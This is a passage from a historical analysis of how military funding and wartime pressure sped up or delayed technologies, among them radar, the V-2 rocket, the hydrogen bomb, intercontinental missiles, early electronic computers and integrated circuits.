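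The contracts were short and flexible. A contractor agreed to investigate a problem and report by a certain date, but chose its own methods. Work usually began on a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Several companies refused the first version because it let the government decide who would own their inventions. OSRD then gave most companies the first right to patent their inventions, with a free licence to the government for military use. The government kept ownership of inventions made at the large university laboratories.

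OSRD also helped with the production and battlefield use of its devices. It had expected manufacturers to copy a working model, but this proved much harder than it sounded. Companies therefore sent engineers to the Rad Lab to learn how a set worked, and the laboratory's scientists continued to help through production. Other scientists went to the front, because soldiers who tested equipment without help often misused it or drew the wrong conclusions. Radar advanced as scientists repeatedly improved one basic technique, whereas the bomb programme pursued several methods at once.

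Much of this work developed existing ideas. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds, but American forces mainly used atabrine, a drug that a German company had developed before the war. Gross and Sampat advise some caution about the usual account of OSRD's success, because much of it comes from people who ran the agency and had policies to promote.

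### Why Germany fell behind

Germany had explored centimetre waves before Britain did. Rudolf Kühnhold, a German navy researcher, tried a wavelength of 13.5 centimetres in the early 1930s, but his transmitter was too weak. In January 1939 officials told researchers to concentrate on longer waves, because technical staff were scarce and nobody had a powerful enough source. The decision was reasonable at the time, but thirteen months later Randall and Boot removed the main objection to short waves by building a powerful source.

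Rivalry between the services also hindered German radar development. The navy hid its excellent air-warning radar from the air force until July 1938, and then tried to stop the air force buying from the same company. Urgency did harm as well. In 1941 an engineer at the electronics company Telefunken proposed a 20-centimetre radar for night fighters, but was told that there was no time for experiments and that he should use the company's existing 50-centimetre technology.

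British researchers faced similar pressure. Bernard Lovell, later a well-known radio astronomer, worked on centimetre radar during the war. He recalled the head of Fighter Command urging his group to get on with the 1.5-metre sets instead. A sympathetic deputy director let them quietly continue with the shorter waves. The Pentagon study recommends strong central direction, but strict direction here might have delayed the more important technology.

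In February 1943 Germany shot down a British bomber carrying H2S, a navigation radar built around the magnetron. Germany had a prototype copy within six months and had largely closed the technical gap by late 1944, though it no longer had enough aircraft to use the new sets. Lovell adds in *My paper on the story of the magnetron* that the Germans had known about the magnetron but had not used it. He calculated that British efforts to keep it secret had delayed his own group's equipment by six months.

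Japan's experience shows that fighting alone was not enough to speed up radar development. Japan had good radio scientists and had been at war in China since 1937, but its army and navy did not commit seriously to radar until after war began in Europe. Even then they ran separate programmes. The British and Americans used an antenna that the Japanese engineer Hidetsugu Yagi had invented in 1926, and the Japanese military learned of its value for radar from British equipment captured in Singapore.

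### Money, organisation and shared secrets

Sharing secrets probably saved the United States the most time. In the summer of 1940 the Americans had scientists, companies and growing budgets, but no usable transmitter. Once they had a magnetron, they built a working microwave set in about four months. The German copy of H2S also suggests that access to another country's equipment saves time, since a captured set quickly revived research that Germany had abandoned. American engineers might have found their own solution in another year or two, but that delay would have covered some of the worst fighting in the Atlantic.

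Organisation mattered most in turning radar sets into a defence. In January 1941 the Royal Air Force flew 198 night sorties for every German bomber it shot down. Improved airborne sets, new ground radar and better methods of directing fighters cut the figure to 47 within months, without the magnetron. Pearl Harbor had no such system when Japan attacked that December. An American radar picked up the Japanese aircraft at close to its maximum range of 150 miles, but the information centre had only two people on duty, and the senior one assumed the aircraft were American bombers.

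Money mainly determined how much radar was produced. OSRD spent roughly $157 million on radar research, while the American armed forces bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, well over the total cost of the atomic bomb. A small university team developed the magnetron. A larger budget could not have replaced good organisation or the magnetron design, which was a British secret. Britain had both but still needed American factories to produce radar in quantity.

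### Radar in civilian life

Air traffic control benefited most directly from wartime radar research. The physicist Luis Alvarez realised at the Rad Lab that a radar accurate enough to aim guns could also guide a pilot down through cloud. Ground controllers used his system to talk pilots down during the war, and again in the Berlin airlift of 1948–49. Airports later adopted it, along with search radars based on other wartime designs. Loran, a radio navigation system from the same laboratory, covered about 30 per cent of the Earth's surface by the end of the war and served civilian ships for decades.

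The magnetron became the core component of the microwave oven, and part of the Rad Lab survived as MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics. The Rad Lab's staff published 28 volumes that shared their secret wartime methods with civilian engineers. By 1960, inventors in the county around MIT were producing ten times as many electronics patents as before the war.

Radar research also improved semiconductors, the materials from which engineers later made transistors and computer chips. Ordinary radio valves worked poorly as detectors of very short waves, so receivers used small crystals of silicon or germanium instead. To make these reliable, wartime researchers had to learn to purify the materials and control traces of other elements. Bell Laboratories built the first transistor from germanium in 1947. Radar programmes had funded much of the materials research on which this work relied, although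 the idea of the transistor did not come from radar.

Airlines and telephone companies would have wanted many of these products even without a war. But the war probably brought civilian microwave technology forward by several years, because the armed forces paid for the factories and trained thousands of engineers before any commercial market existed.

### Limits of the wartime model

Politicians who want rapid progress on a difficult problem often call for a new Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat think OSRD is often the better comparison, because it handled dozens of problems at once, but they doubt that its approach would transfer easily. OSRD developed equipment for armed forces that could order it in bulk and train people to use it, whereas new energy technology has to suit private users around the world, many of whom have already paid for older equipment. International cooperation would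 also be harder than it was between wartime allies with a common enemy.

The research system has also changed. In 1940 Bush could draw on a few dozen universities and several hundred companies, and by October 1941 OSRD had involved 78 per cent of America's leading physicists. The United States now has nearly 300 active research universities and thousands of capable companies, and expertise is spread across many more countries. OSRD could invent procedures as it went along, while established agencies already have theirs. Politics is also more divided, and Gross and Sampat suggest this may have hampered the American research response to COVID-19.

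They still see a use for the model in acute emergencies, when many urgent problems appear together and someone has to identify the ones nobody is working on. Even then, parallel projects can interfere with each other. OSRD supported attempts to make penicillin synthetically while companies were learning to grow it from mould. The synthetic programme did not succeed during the war, but because it might have, companies were reportedly slower to build the plants that did work.

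## Military buyers, long-range rockets and the hydrogen bomb

Large rockets had no possible civilian customers before the Second World War, while radar had a few. Around 1930, a rocket big enough to reach the edge of space would have been very expensive and flown only once, and nobody would have paid to send anything on it. Ruttan argues that private firms have little incentive to develop a radically new technology when most of the benefits would go to others, and that their managers can rarely wait ten or twenty years for a return.

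Enthusiasts tried anyway. Germany had a craze for spaceflight in the late 1920s, with rocket-powered cars and small amateur clubs. In the United States, the physicist Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 and later lived partly on grants from the Guggenheim family. His highest rocket flight, in 1937, reached less than three kilometres.

### How the German army took over

The German army had more money and a clearer purpose. Karl Becker, an ordnance officer, had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into the city from 80 miles away in 1918. He wanted solid-fuelled rockets to deliver chemical weapons on the battlefield, and liquid-fuelled missiles that would outrange any gun. In late 1932 his office recruited Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student, from the leading rocket club in Berlin. The army gave von Braun a secret doctoral project and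 space at a test range. By 1934 the club had broken up, and the army dominated German rocketry.

Hitler came to power just after von Braun began work, and rearmament soon removed most limits on spending. The air force joined the programme in 1935, and a large research centre opened at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, in 1937. Neufeld, in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, describes how the army's leaders, many of them former artillery officers, approved the missile later called the V-2. It was meant to carry a tonne of explosive 270 kilometres, twice the range of the Paris Gun with a hundred times the payload.

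Historians disagree about why the German army was interested in rockets. Hunt, in *Lost In Space*, repeats the common explanation that rockets offered a way around the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German artillery. He also writes that the state sponsored the amateur clubs. Neufeld, a Smithsonian curator who has worked extensively in the programme's archives, calls the treaty story a myth in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). His account is probably more reliable, and if he is right, the army would have wanted long-range rockets even without the treaty.

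### The V-2 in the war

Before the war, the army expected the V-2 to be ready in 1943. Days after the invasion of Poland, its commander moved the date up to September 1941, and Becker soon asked for the missile factory to be finished by May 1941. These dates had little technical basis. The first launch failed in June 1942, and the first success came on 3 October, when a missile flew 190 kilometres. In the winter of 1943–44, missiles on training launches in Poland kept breaking up as they fell back through the atmosphere. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September 1944, well after the pre-war target of 1943.

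Technical problems caused most of the missile's delay, although Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, later blamed Hitler. Hitler cut the programme's steel from 6,000 to 2,000 tons a month in November 1939, and its priority rose and fell after that. Neufeld finds that these disputes over steel and priority delayed the missile by only a few months, with perhaps a few more lost because too many weapons had top priority. The cuts mainly slowed the factory, which did not yet have a working missile to build.

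The fighting itself did little to speed up the V-2. Rearmament had already provided the money, the staff and the research centre. The war brought university researchers into the programme, but it also led to rushed decisions, such as keeping a makeshift engine with eighteen small fuel injectors because nobody had time to develop a single large one. The 1943 date might well have slipped in peacetime too, so missing it does not prove that the war caused a delay.

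As with the atomic bomb, the people running the programme believed they were in a race. In December 1939 Dornberger claimed that France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were all intensively developing long-range rockets. The following year he noted that news of Goddard had stopped and took this as a sign of a secret American programme. No such programme existed, and he had no intelligence to support the claim.

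British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, and Germany moved production to tunnels near Nordhausen. Concentration camp prisoners enlarged the tunnels and built the missiles. The rocket programme's managers had agreed to use prisoners several months before the raid, so the SS did not force the decision on them. During the first winter the prisoners slept underground amid the dust from blasting. About 3,000 died there, and the SS sent another 3,000 who were ill or dying to other camps, where they died.

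Between 20,000 and 25,000 of the 60,000 people sent to this camp system died. Neufeld (2020), in *“Wonder Weapons” and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2. He thinks up to 10,000 more people could have died at the programme's other sites, but nobody has tried to count those deaths.

Germany built about 6,000 V-2s and launched just over 3,000, mostly at London and Antwerp. Hunt reports 2,754 civilian deaths in Britain. The deadliest strike killed 567 people in and around an Antwerp cinema. Neufeld puts all Allied deaths from the V-2 at slightly more than 5,000, which is fewer than two per missile launched and at most half the number of prisoners who died making the missiles.

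### What the V-2 cost Germany

Neufeld estimates that Germany spent about two billion marks on the V-2. This was roughly $500 million to $800 million, depending on the exchange rate, or between a quarter and just over two-fifths of the Manhattan Project's cost. Germany had a much smaller economy than the United States, so the two projects' economic burdens were closer than these figures suggest.

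Other estimates measure the cost in aircraft. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *V-2* (2008) discusses a book review in which the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked for the RAF's Bomber Command, called the V-2 a poor use of scarce resources. He thought each missile cost as much as a high-performance fighter, so 6,000 missiles would equal 6,000 fighters. Weapons and Warfare cites a much higher estimate from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war. It put German production of V-weapons in 1944–45 at the equivalent of 24,000 fighters.

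The higher figure includes the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft. Neufeld (2020) says in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* that a V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1 and that Germany launched about 22,000 V-1s. If each V-1 cost a tenth as much as a fighter, adding them raises Dyson's figure to only about 8,000 fighters. Tunnels, launch sites and fuel plants may explain some of the remaining gap, but the two estimates are hard to reconcile.

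Even at the lower estimate, the V-2 was poor value for money. The missiles carried about 3,000 tons of explosive in seven months, while Allied bombers could drop thousands of tons in a day. But Germany ran short of trained pilots and aviation fuel in 1944, so it could not have made full use of thousands of extra fighters.

The V-weapons drew Allied bombers away from other targets, which is the best argument that Germany got something for its money. Hunt writes that the Allies dropped 120,000 tons of bombs on suspected launch sites and related targets, with almost no effect on the V-2's deployment. But much of this bombing was aimed at V-1 sites, and once the V-2 attacks began, the Allies diverted few forces against them because they could do so little to stop them.

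Neufeld argues that the V-2 came too early, rather than too late to save Germany, as is popularly believed. In his view, a long-range missile needed accurate guidance or a nuclear warhead to be useful, and no one had either yet. German military funding therefore accelerated a technology that mainly benefited other countries after the war.

### Captured rockets without a buyer

In the National WWII Museum interview, Neufeld estimates that the V-2 brought forward intercontinental missiles and space rockets "by as much as a decade". The estimate is his expert judgement rather than a calculation.

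The United States brought over at least 1,000 German and Austrian specialists by the 1960s under a programme best known as Paperclip. Von Braun's group, only about a fifth of them, worked in Texas and then in Huntsville, Alabama, where it developed the Redstone, a larger army missile based on the V-2. Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, came from the aircraft company Convair, whose engineers had begun their own designs in 1946. They used swivelling engines and thin tanks kept rigid by internal pressure, neither of which the V-2 had. Ruttan's claim that early American missile capacity rested almost entirely on the captured people and equipment is therefore too strong.

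The Soviet Union restarted some V-2 production in occupied Germany, and in October 1946 it moved German engineers to Soviet territory. Two years later it launched the R-1, a Soviet-built copy of the V-2. By then engineers under Sergei Korolev were doing most of the important work, and the Germans contributed little to later missiles. German help probably saved the Soviet Union several years at the start.

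Governments with access to rocket technology did not always pay to develop it. The United States stopped funding Convair's missile project in 1947. France cancelled a plan for an enlarged V-2 the next year, and Britain declined to fund a proposed version that could carry a person. All three countries had German engineers or equipment available, but their governments preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

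A long-range missile was an inefficient way to deliver ordinary explosives. German engineers had sketched the A10, a two-stage rocket that would have weighed 100 tons and carried one ton of explosive across the Atlantic. Early atomic bombs weighed more than four tons, so a missile to carry one would have had to be far larger. Interest in long-range missiles grew once a small warhead could destroy a city even if it landed several kilometres off target.

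### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, which joins light ones. Fusion needs temperatures of tens of millions of degrees, so a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion. In principle, adding more fusion fuel can make the explosion as large as the builder wants. The physicist Edward Teller had pursued the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1942, but the Manhattan Project gave it low priority, and work continued slowly after the war.

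The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, then pressed for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, for their view, and at the end of October they unanimously opposed such a programme.

The advisers objected to the bomb partly for practical reasons. Nobody had a design that worked, and making tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb seemed to need, would reduce plutonium production. Improved atomic bombs could already destroy almost any military target. The advisers also objected on moral grounds. Six of them warned that the weapon could become an instrument of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil in any light and suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it.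 They thought a country breaking the pledge would have to test its bomb, and others would probably detect the test.

Most of the commissioners also opposed a crash programme, but military leaders and influential members of Congress argued that the United States could not risk letting the Soviet Union build the weapon first. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that he had told the commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. By most accounts, his final meeting with his advisers lasted only a few minutes, and he mainly wanted to know whether the Soviet Union could build one.

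The hydrogen bomb still had no workable design when it won political approval. Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others in 1950 showed that Teller's design would probably fail. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a better approach, in which radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel before the fuel ignites. The United States tested a two-stage device based on this approach on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as about ten million tons (ten megatons) of TNT, nearly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The apparatus was not yet a usable weapon, because it weighed about 80 tons and its liquid fuel needed refrigeration. Tests in 1954 showed that solid fuel, which needed no refrigeration, could make the design usable as a weapon.

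In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that surrounded an atomic bomb's core with layers of fusion fuel. It was small enough for an aircraft to carry, but engineers could not easily scale it up to several megatons. The first Soviet two-stage bomb followed in November 1955.

The physicist Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have followed the scientists' advice. If the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb first, he thought, the United States could have matched it before the Soviet lead became dangerous. If he was right, Truman's decision brought the American bomb forward by perhaps a few years. It may have done less to speed up the Soviet bomb, because Soviet physicists had begun work on theirs well before Truman's announcement. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both Soviet devices, later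 wrote that Stalin would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did.

### Small warheads and large missiles

The hydrogen bomb changed the value of a long-range missile because of the way in which blast damage grows:

*radius of destruction = constant × (explosive energy)^(1/3)*

A bomb with 50 times the energy destroys buildings over a radius about 3.7 times as large. A 20-kiloton atomic bomb, like the one dropped on Nagasaki, can wreck ordinary houses up to about two kilometres away, and a one-megaton bomb can do so up to about seven. By Hunt's figures, half the V-2s fell within an area of 200 square miles, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 13 kilometres. A missile with a megaton warhead would need to be more accurate than the V-2, but it would no longer need to be precise.

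In 1951 the US Air Force required the Atlas missile to carry a heavy atomic warhead and be accurate to about 450 metres. The missile would have been enormous, and nobody knew how to guide it so precisely over thousands of kilometres. By late 1953 weapons designers expected to be able to make light hydrogen bombs. The Air Force asked the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists under the mathematician John von Neumann, to review its long-range missiles.

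The committee reported in February 1954 that a warhead of roughly 700 kilograms could have a yield of about a megaton, and that an accuracy of four to six kilometres would be good enough. Convair reduced its design from five engines to three and cut the launch weight by nearly half. The committee also called for new management and more money, and the Air Force reorganised Atlas as a crash programme. It ordered alternative engines and guidance systems, and later a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed.

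The Soviet Union approved its own intercontinental missile, the R-7, in May 1954. It was much larger than Atlas because Soviet designers expected to need a far heavier warhead. Sakharov recalled that the required payload came from his estimate for a bomb the Soviet Union never built. The R-7 flew successfully over its intended test range in August 1957, and on 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

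The R-7 was a poor weapon because it took hours to prepare and needed huge launch sites that were easy to find, so the Soviet Union deployed only a few. But an overestimate of how heavy a hydrogen bomb would be had left the rocket with extra power, which made it an excellent space launcher and contributed to the Soviet lead in space. Versions of it still carry crews into orbit.

The United States had planned to launch its first satellite on Vanguard, a rocket for scientific research, but in December 1957 the rocket rose a few feet and exploded. Von Braun's group instead launched Explorer 1 in January 1958 on a rocket derived from the Redstone. Atlas later carried the first American astronauts into orbit.

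Military buyers also paid for many of the first satellites. Ruttan notes that the first fully successful Corona spy satellite, launched in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all previous flights by American U-2 spy planes combined. Communications companies began paying for launches in the 1960s, but they could use launchers that governments had already developed from missiles. It is hard to see who else would have financed the first launcher before a satellite business existed. The V-2 and the Cold War together may therefore have brought space launchers forward by more than the decade Neufeld credits to the V-2.

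### What drove the arms race

One explanation for the arms race is that each superpower built weapons in response to the other. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" in 1967. Another emphasises pressure from weapons laboratories, companies and military services that wanted money for their own projects. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) that the United States and the Soviet Union developed weapons through different internal processes.

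| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Intercontinental missile given priority | May 1954 | May 1954 |
| First satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 |
| First full-range missile flight | November 1958 | August 1957 |

Each side's reaction to the other explains some of the most important decisions. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet test of 1949 led directly to Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Reaction explains the missile programmes less well. The two governments gave long-range missiles priority in the same month, before either had seen the other fly one. Both had come to expect powerful hydrogen warheads, and the Soviet Union also wanted missiles because American bombers could reach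 it from bases in Europe and Asia.

The so-called missile gap also shows that governments often reacted to imagined threats. In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped reduce the official estimate to between 10 and 25. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, plus other missiles on submarines. McNamara later conceded that the country had built more than it needed because it was unsure of Soviet plans.

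Internal pressure helps explain why the programme continued. Teller and his allies had wanted the hydrogen bomb for years, and the Soviet test gave them an opportunity. The US Army and Air Force developed separate medium-range missiles that did much the same job, a rivalry like the German one between the V-2 and the V-1. But military services did not always push for new weapons. Many Air Force leaders preferred bombers, and civilian officials and outside scientists had to press them to take Atlas seriously. Scientists were also divided, and some of the most eminent had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

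Evangelista's explanation accounts for some of these differences. He argued that American weapons usually began with scientists and officers who saw a technical possibility, recruited supporters and then used a foreign threat to win approval. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged people lower down from promoting new ideas. Major changes usually came when the leadership, which could mobilise resources very quickly, responded to a development abroad.

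The American hydrogen bomb and the Soviet atomic bomb both fit this pattern closely. The R-7 fits less clearly. The Soviet leadership approved it, but Korolev had promoted long-range rockets for years, and there was no American intercontinental missile to copy. Evangelista based his argument mainly on a detailed study of short-range nuclear weapons, so it may describe those better than the large strategic programmes. Rivalry seems to explain why governments were willing to pay, while scientists and officers largely determined which projects were ready when the money came.

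### What the Korean War added

The Korean War began in June 1950, nearly five months after Truman's announcement on the hydrogen bomb. American officials had already drafted a plan for a large military build-up, known as NSC-68, but Truman had not agreed to pay for it. The war removed much of the resistance to funding it, and US military spending rose from about $14 billion in the 1950 budget year to about $53 billion in 1953.

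Much of this money went to the fighting and conventional forces, but some paid for nuclear factories and weapons research. The government built new reactors in South Carolina to make plutonium and tritium, and expanded uranium enrichment. The American stockpile grew from about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to nearly 1,200 in 1953. The army began studies for the Redstone in the summer of 1950, and the Air Force gave Convair a new contract for long-range missile studies in January 1951. Ruttan also credits the war with persuading IBM to enter the computer business.

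The effect on the hydrogen bomb was smaller. Some of the new money helped to build and test devices, but the main obstacle in 1950 was the lack of a workable design, which Ulam and Teller later devised. The Atlas missile progressed slowly during the Korean War. It became a priority in 1954, after the armistice, when lighter warheads made it practical.

The war also had a lasting political effect. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, wanted to avoid another long, expensive ground war and relied more heavily on nuclear weapons because they seemed cheaper than large armies. He cut military spending after the armistice, but in 1955 it was still about three times its pre-war level. That September he made the intercontinental missile a top national priority.

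## Military orders, secrecy and the computer

Designing and aiming weapons takes a lot of arithmetic. Before the Second World War, people did most of it on desk calculators, and the table of ranges for a new gun could take months. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to produce these tables faster. But several inventors had already begun work on automatic calculators in peacetime, some without military money.

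### Six early machines

| Machine | Who paid | What it did | First ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Number Calculator, New York | Bell Telephone Laboratories | Arithmetic for telephone engineers | January 1940 |
| Z3, Berlin | Konrad Zuse and friends, with some money from a German aviation institute | Programmable engineering calculations | May 1941 |
| Atanasoff–Berry computer, Iowa | Iowa State College and a private foundation | Sets of linear equations | 1942, never fully reliable |
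| Harvard Mark I | Mostly IBM | Mathematical tables, then US Navy calculations | January 1943 at IBM, 1944 at Harvard |
| Colossus, Bletchley Park | British government | Helped to break a German teleprinter cipher | Early 1944 |
| ENIAC, Philadelphia | US Army | Artillery tables and weapons calculations | Late 1945 |

George Stibitz's machine at Bell, Zuse's Z3 and the Harvard Mark I all calculated with moving parts, mainly relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. The Mark I managed about three additions a second. ENIAC used vacuum tubes (called valves in Britain), which have no moving parts and switch far faster, and it could do 5,000 additions a second.

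The physicist John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry used tubes before any army paid for an electronic computer, and they spent only several thousand dollars. Their arithmetic circuits worked, but the card system that held intermediate results made errors. In 1942 both men left for war work, and the college never completed a patent application. The war also hindered Zuse. The German army called him up in 1939, officials declined to fund a colleague's plan for an electronic version, and Allied bombs destroyed the Z3.

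Colossus owed its speed to Tommy Flowers, a telephone engineer at the British Post Office. He had used valves in experimental exchanges in the 1930s and knew that they rarely failed if left on. Codebreakers doubted that a machine with some 1,600 valves could run for long, but Flowers built it in less than a year, and Britain had ten by the end of the war. However, Colossus did one kind of job and could not easily do others.

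The army ordered ENIAC in 1943 from John Mauchly and Presper Eckert at the University of Pennsylvania. The machine had 18,000 tubes and filled 1,800 square feet, according to Langlois's *Computers and Semiconductors*. Langlois puts its cost at about $750,000, though other accounts give just under $500,000. ENIAC was finished too late for the war, and its first major task was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

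The war therefore did more to increase the size of electronic computers than to originate the idea. Atanasoff's machine had about 300 tubes, and no college or company was ready in 1943 to pay for the 18,000 that ENIAC used. The ENIAC project also attracted John von Neumann, whose 1945 report described a computer that keeps its instructions in memory along with its data, so that changing the program no longer meant rewiring the machine. A computer at the University of Manchester first ran a program stored this way in June 1948.

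### How a first buyer lowers the price

Economists often use a learning curve to describe how costs fall as manufacturers gain experience:

*unit cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d*

Here *r* is the fraction by which unit cost falls each time total output doubles, and *d* is the number of doublings. If cost falls by a quarter with each doubling, then after ten doublings, when total output is about a thousand times what it was at the start, each unit costs about 6 per cent of the original amount. Civilian customers might buy at that price, but someone has to buy the expensive early units first.

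Armed forces are well suited to this role because they may value a small gain in weight or reliability more than a large saving. Semiconductor devices, such as transistors, do the work of vacuum tubes in a small piece of solid material. According to *Anteing Up*, a RAND study of the microelectronics industry (Slomovic, 1988), the military paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did in the middle and late 1950s.

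Military orders speed up a technology by as long as civilians would otherwise have taken to start buying it. If civilians were about to buy it anyway, the gain is small.

### From a flight simulator to SAGE

The Whirlwind project, which led to the largest early order for computers, had nearly lost its funding before then. It began in 1944, when the US Navy asked MIT for a flight simulator that could imitate any aircraft. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work, decided that only a digital machine could respond quickly enough, and the simulator became a general-purpose computer. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) documents its rising cost. Forrester first planned to spend $875,000 over two years, but by 1947 his estimate for the computer alone was almost $3 million. By 1949 Whirlwind was taking nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget,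 and the Office then planned to cut the project's annual funding from $1.15 million to $250,000.

The Soviet atomic test of 1949 saved Whirlwind, because the Air Force now feared Soviet bombers and wanted a computer that could track them in flight. Whirlwind became the starting point for the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which combined radar reports over telephone lines, tracked aircraft and helped controllers direct interceptors. The computers had to keep up with events and run day and night. Forrester's first memory tubes were expensive and unreliable, so he developed magnetic core memory, which stores each digit in a tiny magnetised ring.

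IBM built 54 computers for SAGE, by Ruttan's count, and had more than 7,000 people on the project at its peak. The company learned to mass-produce core memory, which it then used in commercial machines. It also drew on SAGE when it built a reservation system for American Airlines, because selling seats from many cities at once posed similar problems. SAGE was less successful as an air defence. By the time the whole system was running in the early 1960s, the Soviet Union had missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

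SAGE was one part of a large government market. The National Research Council estimates that the government supplied about three-quarters of the money in the computer field in the 1950s. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in that decade and still paid for 35 per cent in 1963. IBM built its 701 computer, first called the Defense Calculator, partly because the nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore had each promised to buy at least one.

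### Chips for missiles and the Moon

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of semiconductor. The armed forces wanted such a device because their electronics kept breaking down. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official account from the mid-1960s, describes complex equipment that often ran for only minutes between failures. Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but engineers used so many of them that the wiring between parts became the weak point.

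Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working chip in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor devised a version that factories could make. The Air Force was then backing a different approach, called molecular electronics. The official account therefore gives defence policy and Air Force management too much credit for the chip's invention. Slomovic notes, however, that Texas Instruments apparently had military customers in mind, and the Air Force soon gave the company a $1.15 million development contract. In October 1961 the company and the Air Force demonstrated two versions of the same small computer, one made from separate parts and the other from chips.

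Private customers were still sceptical. IBM, the largest of them, decided against integrated circuits for its System/360 computers, although Ruttan writes that it used them. Two government decisions in 1962 moved chips into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. The Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile, which needed a longer range without reducing its payload. New engines would have been expensive, so designers made the electronics lighter.

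The Apollo computers used 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, and the Minuteman missile program overtook Apollo as the largest buyer by 1965. That year the missile's electronics contractor bought $16 million worth of chips, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). This was about a fifth of American sales. The sales and government shares below come from Slomovic, and the average prices come from the economist John Tilton.

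| Year | Sales of integrated circuits | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 |
| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 |

Dividing sales by price suggests that output rose from about 80,000 chips in 1962 to more than 130 million in 1968. On these figures, the average price fell by a little under a quarter each time total output doubled. Some of that fall would have come from new methods that did not depend on volume, so the government's orders do not explain all of it. The government's early shares of sales are also estimates. Electronics World put the military share of 1964 sales at about 65 per cent, well below the table's 85 per cent, though the table's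 figure includes civilian agencies such as NASA.

Besides adding volume, government purchases gave small companies cash through advance payments, and engineers on the missile programme told suppliers exactly how their chips had failed. The armed forces also wanted at least two suppliers for each part, which forced companies to share their methods. None of this required fighting, since Minuteman and Apollo both came from the rivalry with the Soviet Union, and the United States made both choices before it sent large combat forces to Vietnam.

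### Ruttan's history without the military

Ruttan's boldest claim in his broader thesis about military buyers concerns computers. He cites two historians of computing, Kenneth Flamm and Paul Edwards, for the view that the modern computer arrived at least a decade earlier because of military support. He dates the computer's large contribution to American productivity to the 1990s, and concludes that without the military this contribution would have come no earlier than the start of the twenty-first century.

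In Ruttan's account, army and navy contracts paid for almost all the early development of the electronic computer. Eckert and Mauchly started a company in 1946, and navy codebreaking engineers started another, but the office-equipment firm that bought both had little enthusiasm for selling computers. IBM entered the market because of the Korean War and learned to build advanced machines through SAGE. He argues that without military orders, the established companies would have waited much longer to enter the market.

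The demand for calculation makes a delay of that length doubtful. Banks, insurers and government offices rented large numbers of IBM's punched-card machines before the war. In 1948 IBM introduced the 604, an electronic calculator with more than a thousand tubes, and eventually built over 5,000. The US Census Bureau ordered one of the first three Univacs, the earliest American computers on the commercial market. In Britain the catering company J. Lyons built its own computer, LEO, which began regular work on its bakeries' costs in November 1951.

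The war influenced these examples too. Many of the engineers had learned electronics on radar, and LEO copied a Cambridge University computer whose designer, Maurice Wilkes, had attended a course on ENIAC's successors. Still, the examples show that businesses were willing to pay for electronic calculation within a few years of 1945.

The transistor supports Ruttan's argument even less. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director at Bell Laboratories, saw that telephone exchanges would eventually need electronic switches to handle more calls. William Shockley tried to build a solid-state amplifier there in 1939 and failed. The laboratory succeeded in December 1947, using the company's own money. Slomovic reports no evidence that military demand played a significant part; the telephone system was a large enough market to justify the research. Wartime work on radar detectors had supplied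 purer germanium, which probably helped the transistor arrive sooner, but the aim came from the telephone business.

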